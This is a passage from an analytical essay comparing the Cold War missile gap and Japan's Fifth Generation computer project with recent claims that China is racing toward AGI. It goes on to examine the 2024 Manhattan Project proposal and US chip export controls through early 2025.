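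They had a reasonable excuse, since large parts of the country had not been photographed. But a lack of evidence should count for more when the thing is hard to hide. Half a million builders are harder to hide than an interest in AGI, which a government can leave out of its published plans.

### Who gained, and what the United States built

The Air Force gave some of the highest estimates. It competed with the Army and Navy for money, and a large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one. Officers at its Strategic Air Command claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington had been secretary of the Air Force and wanted to be president. He took the claim to President Eisenhower, who knew that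 the bomber scare had proved unfounded and wasn't persuaded. Khrushchev also gained from the high estimates and encouraged them, announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs.

The Army and Navy also had an interest, because a small Soviet missile force would weaken the Air Force's case and leave more money for them. Their colleagues discounted their low estimates partly for that reason, but those estimates were the closest to the truth. Anyone who ignored every estimate from an interested party would have lost the most accurate ones as well as the least accurate.

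After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Gresham writes in a military history magazine that the Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, about ten times as many as the country eventually built. The supposed missile gap helped to justify this build-up but can't fully explain it, because the Air Force started deploying Minuteman in late 1962, a year after the government had learned that the gap was in America's favour.

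The Soviets did build many ICBMs later. An estimate published by the Office of the Historian put them at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. American missiles may have helped provoke this buildup, making the prediction partly self-fulfilling, but the Soviets had probably started urgent work on their better missile in about 1958, well before Minuteman, so they may have wanted a large force anyway. If so, the Americans correctly predicted that the Soviets would build one but badly overestimated how fast.

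### What Japan tried to build

Japan's government, by contrast, announced its plans at an international conference. In October 1981 it described a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, hold conversations and understand pictures. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo the following April to run the project, with young researchers on loan from Fujitsu, Hitachi and other firms.

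They bet on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can infer that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Harder problems need huge numbers of these inferences, many of them independent of one another, so ICOT designed parallel machines, in which hundreds of processors work at the same time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost of the whole effort at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

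Edward Feigenbaum, who led a major American group working on similar AI, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book about the project in 1983. In *The fifth generation* (1984), an extract printed in a computer magazine, they wrote that Japan's survival as a nation was at stake. They argued that superior knowledge technology would give its holder "an unequivocal advantage" in economics and war, and that Japan might have such technology by the mid-1990s. They said the United States would have to join in eventually and urged it to do so at once.

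They also reported details that might have calmed their readers. On a visit in August 1982, they found 40 researchers sharing a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and some terminals. Some of the participating companies expected the project to become an international embarrassment and had sent staff only because Japan's trade ministry pressured them.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy visited too and was less alarmed. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), preserved in the SAILDART archive, he pointed out that the project was a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. He asked who was working on common sense, which he considered essential for intelligent machines, and was told that no one was. He expected the parallel machines to work but doubted the project would meet its other goals, because they depended on scientific discoveries that could not be scheduled.

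### What the project and the responses achieved

McCarthy was mostly right. In its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, ICOT reported parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, a programming language for them and a working operating system. One theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one. These are ICOT's own claims, but in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the outside evaluator Bibel (1992) also praised the gains from parallelism.

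But the machines didn't think, and Japanese companies didn't want them. A June 1992 *New York Times* article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government was offering the software free to anyone. The computer industry had moved in another direction. The article credited the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

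By then other countries had spent years responding. A group of American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Texas. Such cooperation risked breaking antitrust law, so Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. The act required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition, and it limited registered ventures' liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. It remained law after fear of the Japanese project faded. MCC's best-known project, Cyc, tried to give computers common sense by having people write down everyday facts, but it never produced a generally intelligent machine. MCC closed in the early 2000s.

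*Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, also lists Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT as responses to Japan. Alvey began in 1983 and put about £350 million of public and private money into joint research by companies and universities. Its evaluators later found that it had strengthened research and collaboration but had not made British computer firms competitive.

The biggest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, aiming to build machines that could see, speak and reason, including self-driving vehicles. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, Roland and Shiman concluded that the programme never achieved machine intelligence but had some remarkable technical successes. The programme's managers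 dropped the weaker parts and turned to high-performance computing.

Roland and Shiman also found that Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, came to believe that the Fifth Generation was not a major threat. Cooper used the project as a political argument for funding computer research, which his colleague Robert Kahn already wanted to expand. A belief about a rival can shape policy even when the official in charge doesn't hold it, as long as the people who control the money do.

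### Whether a false alarm can be worth it

Some Americans saw a benefit in the scare over Japan's Fifth Generation project. According to a 1980s paper that the Nautilus Institute (2012) has put online, the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to computer research. The missile gap is an even better example of a scare with a useful result. Bird and Bird credit the political pressure over Soviet missiles with helping to bring about the spy satellites that exposed the mistake.

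This is a good argument that the money wasn't simply wasted. It's a weaker argument for raising false alarms, because the same research might have gone ahead under an honest description, and fear affects which research gets funded. McCarthy warned in 1983 that hopes of quick applications were already drawing too many students away from basic research. He thought an Apollo-style programme would be disastrous for AI, because its managers would cut everything outside the plan without knowing what would turn out to matter. The American commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 wanted something similar. Their proposal also carries a risk that the 1980s programmes didn't. If AGI is as dangerous as many researchers fear, a needless race might do far more harm than wasting money.

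### How far the comparison with China holds

Someone who inferred intention from capacity, as the Air Force analysts did, might easily take China's large stock of AI chips as evidence of an AGI programme. The sceptic in ChinaTalk replies that buyers spread the chips thinly. Like the CIA's discovery about the tail numbers, this reply concerns how a country uses its capacity, which is better evidence of what it wants than the capacity itself.

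In Japan the state was enthusiastic and had to push some companies, whereas in China several company heads talk about AGI far more eagerly than the government does. Those who raised the alarm about the Fifth Generation project were right about its goals, but the technology didn't deliver. AI now works far better than anything ICOT built, so people who raise an alarm about China could be wrong about Beijing's goals and still be right that AGI is feasible.

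It will also be harder to find out who was right about China's AI strategy. Analysts could count missile launchers, and ICOT had a deadline and a list of goals, but the half-sentence about AGI in China's Five-Year Plan gives them nothing comparable to check. Chinese capacity is easier to check than Soviet capacity was, at least where companies release their models, but analysts can infer little from a model's abilities about what the state plans to do with it.

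Two false alarms are too few to show how often alarms are false, and American intelligence has also underestimated its rivals. Kaplan describes how Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Brewer had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and couldn't accept that another country had matched his and his colleagues' work. The CIA and the Air Force remembered this when the Navy produced its low missile estimates, and it gave them one more reason not to take those estimates seriously.

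## Warnings of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, 2017 and 2024

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. Less than two weeks later, Americans could read the whole plan in English in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). The plan set goals for three dates and targets for the size of China's AI industry.

| By | What China should have achieved | Core AI industry | Related industries |
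|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with the world's most advanced | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some world-leading technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications, making China the "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

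A trillion yuan was worth about $138 billion in 2024. That would be a big industry, but planners who expected machines to do most human work by 2030 would presumably have picked a much bigger number.

The English translation of the plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its closest passage, on combining human and machine intelligence, calls for systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, found the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, in the plan. The translators probably rendered it as "common AI", which appears in an item about models for big data, under one of eight areas of basic theory. The plan covers farms, courts, hospitals and traffic in far more detail. Wang Zhigang, a vice minister, listed deep learning and collaboration between people and machines among the new features of the "new generation"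 of AI in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

The plan did include a large state project, a new AI "mega-project" in basic theory and shared technologies that would be linked to existing research programmes. It also called for an office in the science ministry to carry out the plan. But the planners wanted companies to choose the technology and wanted market forces to dominate. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and described the bureaucracy as "lurching into motion" behind them.

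### How American defence circles read the plan

American military readers had good reason to take the plan seriously. The planners called AI a new focus of international competition, wanted a "first-mover advantage", and meant to use civilian advances in military command and equipment. They also admitted that China lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The US Air Force's China institute republished the translation as *In Their Own Words* and kept the translators' description of the plan as "aspirational".

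In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report, in 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. Beijing had stated roughly that goal, and reaching it didn't require a secret programme or AGI.

The *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) from SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt later founded, cites the 2021 report in support of regularly comparing American technological capabilities with those of adversaries. Such comparisons might have caught an error about China's capacity, but they would have been less useful for judging its goals, as the Air Force's estimates of Soviet bombers had shown.

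### The reported Altman briefings

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the New Yorker. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises their account, according to which Altman met US intelligence officials in 2017 and told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He was allegedly seeking billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch".

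The allegation concerns meetings held almost nine years before the article came out. The official was also judging Altman's motives, and Altman may have sincerely believed a rumour. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the article describes memos by OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who later founded AI companies. They are hardly neutral about Altman, but it was an official who dismissed the claim about China.

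Beijing announced its AI mega-project in the same year, and someone who heard about it second-hand might have mistaken it for a secret project to build AGI, though this is only a guess. The mega-project would have been very different from the Manhattan Project, which was secret and had a single goal, because the Chinese government published its plan and included care for the elderly in it.

Later events are stronger evidence against the claim than the agencies' failure to find anything. The original Manhattan Project took about three years. Five years after the alleged briefing, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says surprised China's AI industry. When Baidu responded with its own chatbot in March 2023, its chief executive admitted halfway through the supposedly live demonstration that it was a recording. A secret project could have existed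 and failed, or pursued brain-inspired methods that did not work. But China's leading AI companies showed no sign of having benefited from a successful crash programme.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, on June 4, 2024. Kannegieter (2024), who thought its assumptions needed more scrutiny, summarised its main forecast as AGI by as early as 2027. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues roughly as follows:

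1. Superintelligence will give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. A lead of one to three years would therefore be decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.
3. China is behind, but it could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms.
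4. As AI improves, the Chinese Communist Party will realise what is at stake and make an all-out effort.
5. With superintelligence, the Party could dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent.
6. The United States and its allies must therefore get there first, with enough of a lead to slow down when safety requires it.

For the second step, Aschenbrenner relies on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects superintelligence to give an even greater advantage, enough to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

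The war shows what a lead of 20 or 30 years can do, but not that a lead of a year or two in AI would produce weapons 20 years ahead of a rival's, since a country would still have to test the designs and build them in large numbers. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up the building but concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down.

The third step is about capacity. Huawei's best AI chip at the time delivered a third to a half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip, and Aschenbrenner thought this was good enough. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, because a trillion-dollar computing cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, but China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought American laboratories' better algorithms might soon give them an advantage equivalent to a cluster 10 or even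 100 times larger, but that the laboratories' security was so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms.

The Commission was less impressed by China's chip industry when it reported five months later. It doubted that China could make enough advanced chips with older equipment, because too many of the chips would be faulty.

The fourth step concerns Beijing's goals, and Aschenbrenner worded it carefully. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI, and noted that American companies had bet far more on AI than any Chinese effort. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. Google's recovery shows how fast a rich latecomer can catch up. But Google already wanted to lead in AI, so its example doesn't help predict whether Beijing will decide to try.

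Aschenbrenner also wrote that he did not know the Party's intentions. He pointed instead to its record, including mass surveillance, the camps for Uyghurs and the crackdown in Hong Kong. That record is a good reason to fear what the Party would do with superintelligence, but it isn't evidence that the Party is trying to build it.

Aschenbrenner's essay predicted that China would mobilise as AI advanced, so citing it as proof that China was already racing to AGI in 2024 misreads it. The absence of AGI from Chinese plans at the time doesn't refute the prediction either. It would look wrong if AI advanced as he expected and Beijing still didn't mobilise. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no Chinese race to superintelligence, so the prediction hadn't come true by then, but Aschenbrenner gave no date for it.

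Several of the developments that Aschenbrenner expected to alert the Party, such as trillion-dollar clusters and soaring AI revenues, were likely to come from American companies. An American crash programme would presumably alert it even more. Aschenbrenner would reply that restraint won't last either, because each side could gain so much by secretly breaking an agreement. In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would end up in charge and that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his).

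Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the AI race having a finish line, which critics of the race story doubt. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a personal blog post reviewing his essay's predictions, observes that the predictions all converge on a single decisive event.

### What the Commission proposed

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a project, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years and credits Aschenbrenner with making the idea mainstream. In November 2024, the Commission made a version of it its top recommendation. Michael Kuiken has said he proposed it to the other commissioners, but it's unclear whether the idea came from Aschenbrenner's essay.

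The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign large multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. The Commission's plan was milder than the one Aschenbrenner foresaw. The laboratories would have stayed separate and become government contractors, so they stood to gain from it.

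Commissioner Jacob Helberg stated the belief behind the proposal most clearly when he told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to the military.

### The evidence in the Commission's report

The Commission's report contains no evidence for Helberg's claim. The commissioners mentioned AGI only when they recommended that the United States build it. Their chapter on emerging technologies has a long section on Chinese AI, which supports several other worries about China.

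The Chinese government was putting a lot of money into chips. The Economist Intelligence Unit estimated state-led investment at more than $150 billion since 2014, and a new state-backed fund had raised another $47.5 billion. The government was also building data centres in the west of the country, where energy is cheap, and wanted national computing power to grow by half between 2023 and 2025. But a wish to stop depending on American suppliers would explain all of this even without a Manhattan Project for AGI.

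The evidence on military AI is more worrying in its own right, but dangerous weapons such as drones that recognise targets don't require AGI. CSET studied almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found 119 directly related to AI, mostly for uses such as unmanned vehicles and intelligence gathering. The Commission warned that this sample was small and predated ChatGPT.

Other findings make a centrally directed race look less likely. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models, and Baidu's Robin Li complained that this wasted computing power. A government running a Manhattan Project would probably have pooled those resources. Censors required companies to test their chatbots on 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The chairman of Alibaba thought Chinese firms were at least two years behind American ones. The Commission itself cited a study that found a "diffusion deficit" in China,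 which struggled to spread AI through its universities and industries. That counts against any claim that a diffusion strategy was already working, though Beijing might still have wanted one.

The chapter also contains basic mistakes about AI. It refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that no specialist checked the text closely, which is awkward for a document that proposed a huge AI programme. But they have no bearing on what China wants, and they don't show that the chapter is wrong about the danger of AGI.

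The Commission had a research staff, held a hearing on emerging technologies in February 2024 and consulted experts. It also had good reason to print any evidence that supported its main recommendation. Its failure to cite any is therefore better evidence against a known Chinese race to AGI than AGI's absence from a Chinese plan, because the planners might have wanted to hide a race. But the chapter relied on open sources and also had to cover quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, so the commissioners may not have looked into whether China was pursuing AGI.

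The 2017 plan doesn't settle the matter either, though some critics of the recommendation have tried to use it that way. Chinese leaders may have changed their minds about AI after ChatGPT, as many other people did.

### Why the commissioners wanted to race anyway

In February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's sudden success, Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. This argument did not depend on proof that China was racing. Kuiken said Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was ahead. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair at the time, worried about the United States being "asleep at the switch".

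This argument has some merit. American intelligence has underestimated rivals before, and if AGI gave its owner lasting dominance, waiting for certainty could be disastrous.

But DeepSeek had demonstrated a Chinese company's abilities without revealing what the Chinese state wanted. And if Americans should assume the worst whether or not the agencies find anything, then no finding could be a reason to call off the race. The same reasoning would support a crash programme in any technology where a rival might be hiding something.

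The commissioners said little about the harm a needless race would cause. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks to confront but mainly argued that the American government should have AGI rather than the Chinese government. That preference is reasonable if the owner can control AGI, but it matters much less who builds it first if nobody can.

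### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the programme. The commissioners were still promoting it to lawmakers and officials in February 2025, when Axios reported that Congress was mostly busy with the budget. American companies have since pursued AGI with investors' money, so the government may have felt little need to pay them.

The proposal still affected the debate. *America's Superintelligence Project* cites it as one of the "growing calls" for more government involvement in protecting AI research. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, rejected the Manhattan Project as too narrow a model, but they agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital and so proposed an effort like the Apollo programme. OpenAI used competition with China as an argument in its own request to the government that year. People who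 disagreed about how to race could thus cite or answer one another without checking whether China was racing.

### What a secret programme would leave behind

A secret programme is hard to disprove because secrecy would explain why no one has found it. As with the Soviet missiles, finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search was likely to succeed. In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret AGI project. Finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 18% if the search had a 10% chance of detecting such a project, and to about 5% if it had an 80% chance.

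People who believe the programme exists can reply that it must be smaller or better hidden than the searchers assumed. But a smaller programme is also less likely to win a race, at least if the way to AGI is to train ever-larger models. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that a unified American project could be large enough to bring the growth of training runs forward by several years, for a smaller share of GDP than NASA received during the Apollo programme.

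NASA's share of GDP peaked at about 0.7%. The Commission reports that China spent 2.43% of its GDP on all research and development in 2021, so a project on the Apollo scale would cost more than a quarter as much. Even a project half that size should be visible somewhere, though perhaps not in the official budget. Off-budget money is easier to hide, and the Commission cites an estimate that about 60% of the financing for Chinese science and technology comes from government-related sources once tax breaks and off-budget funds are included.

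Chips and electricity would be harder to hide. In 2024 a secret project would probably have had to take chips from Chinese companies that were already short of them, and those companies' customers and investors would have noticed. It would also need large buildings, cooling and power lines, since a single gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 American homes. A military programme for drones or intelligence analysis would be much easier to hide because, as the Commission pointed out, national security probably needs only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does.

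Theft is the main exception, because if Chinese agents copied a finished American model, as Aschenbrenner feared, China could skip most of the training and the traces would be in American computer networks. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated already. But stealing AI secrets doesn't show that a government is pursuing AGI, since it might want them for its companies or its army. China would also still need a great many chips to run a stolen model as thousands of automated researchers.

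## The chip export controls of 2022 to 2025 and DeepSeek

The Biden administration had already been restricting China's supply of AI chips for two years when the commissioners proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024. Congress never created the project. The officials who wrote the export controls gave reasons other than a race to AGI at the time, though critics often treat the controls as the main product of the belief in such a race.

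The legal method came from Trump's first term. In 2019, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the government put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, but suppliers kept selling to it, arguing that goods made outside the United States weren't American exports. The following year, the Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Nobody can make an advanced chip without American tools, so the department could stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying Huawei. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that he and his colleagues extended this method from Huawei to all of China for certain types of chip.

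### The thresholds of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued on October 7, required a licence to sell China any chip that was above both of two thresholds. One was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. The other was a processing score of 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the number of bits makes the comparison fairer because shorter numbers are easier to process.

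Interconnect speed matters because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for this work, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992. Its interconnect speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The bureau had presumably chosen the thresholds to cover the A100. They also covered the much faster H100, which Nvidia was about to produce in volume.

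Officials reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial. The bureau also required licences for chips and other items going into China's largest supercomputers, and for American tools going to Chinese factories that could make advanced chips. Americans could no longer help run such factories without a licence.

### Nvidia's modified chips

The government expected Chinese customers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. It also assumed that Nvidia would need several years to develop a new chip that stayed below one of the thresholds, according to *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), a former Pentagon AI official's testimony to a House committee.

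Nvidia got around the threshold almost at once. Its chips contain fuses that let it switch off faulty parts after manufacture. By blowing fuses on finished A100s, Nvidia lowered their interconnect speed below the threshold without reducing their processing power. It sold the result to China as the A800, and later sold a modified H100 as the H800. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood by December 2022 that these chips would defeat the purpose of the controls, but it did not ban them until October 2023. In the year before the ban, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China. That figure covers everything Nvidia sold there, so we can't tell from it how many modified chips were sold.

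Part of the delay came from a dispute inside the government. One person told The Wire China that the Commerce Department had proposed letting Nvidia keep selling something "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and three other agencies overruled it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap by dropping the interconnect test and controlling any chip with a processing score of at least 4,800. It also controlled chips scoring at least 1,600 if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without this second test, a Chinese buyer might have built a powerful machine from many small, efficient chips. Ben Buchanan, one of the White House advisers behind the controls, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he would have liked to use performance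 density from the start.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about half the new limit but had very fast memory. This made it poor for training models but good for inference, which is running a finished model for users. McGuire calls its omission from the Biden-era controls an oversight. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 but soon reversed the decision.

The government had misjudged Nvidia, an American company. It had based its forecast of what Chinese laboratories could do on which chips they could buy, so it also misjudged China's capacity.

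### Memory limits and the diffusion rule

In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. An AI chip with too little of this memory spends much of its time idle, however fast its processor is. The limit applied to memory that could move more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered every type then in production. A Chinese company that designed its own processor would therefore struggle to buy memory for it. The bureau also extended its controls to more chipmaking equipment made outside the United States, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own controls under American pressure.

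Officials also worried that China was obtaining chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration responded with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. It put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most of the world, including India, Israel and Poland, was in the middle tier, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027, or more if its government or the companies involved met American security conditions. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the rule as the most comprehensive American attempt yet to regulate the world's access to compute.

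The diffusion rule also contained the first American export control on model weights, a model's trained parameters. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had published the weights. The October 2022 controls didn't cover model weights, although Transformer lists them among the targets.

An Nvidia vice president called the diffusion rule a "200+ page regulatory morass". In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. McGuire said in 2026 that the rule was still technically on the books.

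### What officials said in public

The bureau's explanation of the October 2022 rule cites China's use of advanced chips for military planning, autonomous weapons, nuclear and missile design, and mass surveillance. It also mentions China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, from the State Council's 2017 plan, but it doesn't mention AGI. The bureau restricted sales to the whole country because "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its companies and its army, made it hard to know where a chip would end up.

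The Biden administration also gave a broader public reason for the controls. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022), an assistant secretary of commerce, told companies that the new controls were meant to achieve this. When asked what kind of AI the government had in mind, Kendler replied that the controls depended on the chips' technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

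These two reasons don't justify quite the same policy. Keeping chips out of weapons laboratories requires identifying particular buyers, and even a few thousand smuggled chips might be a serious failure. Securing the largest possible lead depends more on limiting China's total compute, including what internet companies use for chatbots. Biden's instructions supported both approaches. Former officials told The Wire China that he asked them to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls but "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more generally.

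### The reported AGI motive

Later reports gave AGI a larger role. Transformer cites a WIRED article that traced the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had designed every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

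Matheny's background shows that someone involved had thought about very powerful AI, but not why the president approved the rule. The Axios report is closer to direct evidence, but its reporters spoke to officials at the end of the administration, more than two years after the first controls. Transformer itself reports that concern about AGI spread among senior officials after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the October rule was already in force. An AGI motive is therefore more plausible for the later controls, especially the diffusion rule, than for the original ones.

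In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an early 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Buchanan, the former adviser, said the administration had been "building a foundation" for a technology that would arrive after it left office. He called chip controls a "robustly good thing" to do early because they bought time. Late that year he told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions" and that officials had justified them by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking before they considered very powerful AI.

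The two interviews are compatible, since a policy can be good whether or not AGI is coming. But they show that Buchanan was thinking about very powerful AI. He dates his conviction about it to between 2018 and 2020, when researchers described scaling laws, the regular way models improve as developers train them with more compute. McGuire remembers that some of the team were certain the scaling laws would hold, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility and supported the controls because they seemed worthwhile either way. The team imagined AI that could handle wartime logistics, advise commanders and win in cyberwarfare, and thought a model that matched people even at niche tasks would be extremely valuable.

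Both men helped make the policy and would naturally like it to look far-sighted, but they mainly describe a belief about technology. They expected compute to make AI very powerful, and they didn't want China to have as much of it. Neither says in these interviews that he had evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach AGI first. So the controls can't simply be attributed to a mistaken belief about China's goals, though that belief may have helped win support for tightening them.

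### Which controls still make sense without a Chinese race to AGI

The restrictions on supercomputers would be the easiest to defend, because a country that simulates nuclear explosions with American chips is a military problem for the United States whatever it thinks about AGI. The same argument applies, at least in part, to chipmaking equipment, because modern weapons need advanced chips and a Chinese factory that makes those chips can supply the army for years.

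The national ban on AI chips is harder to judge. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, objects that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the army. But the army can still use the models, particularly those whose weights anyone can download. A better objection is that the ban may mostly burden ordinary businesses. The US-China Commission thought that national security requires only a fraction of the compute that the commercial market does. If so, the Chinese army could probably get enough chips despite the ban.

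The case for the ban therefore depends on how much a lead in commercial AI is worth. It could be worth a good deal even without AGI, because the most capable models may be better at finding weaknesses in software or planning military operations. A lead of a few months in these abilities is useful but probably not decisive, unless AI starts improving itself quickly or something else about AGI lets its first owner keep rivals behind. Strict controls are therefore worth much less if superintelligence is a long way off. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* goes further and argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence coming soon. That overlooks the military value of less advanced AI, and the paper's claim that AI progress had plateaued now looks wrong.

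The diffusion rule required the strongest assumptions about China. It restricted friendly countries to stop China from using their data centres, and it made exporting certain model weights an offence. Someone who thinks a single large cluster in the Gulf could give China AGI might accept those restrictions. But if China mostly wants AI for its factories and ministries, capping Poland's chips seems to place a large burden on a friendly country for little gain.

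These losses don't depend on what China wants. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, although sales there nearly tripled. Beijing retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Anyone unsure whether China is racing has to weigh such losses against the chance that it is or might start.

### DeepSeek's training cost

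On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. Many people had heard that DeepSeek had matched the best American models for under $6 million. If that was true, banning the export of large numbers of expensive chips seemed pointless.

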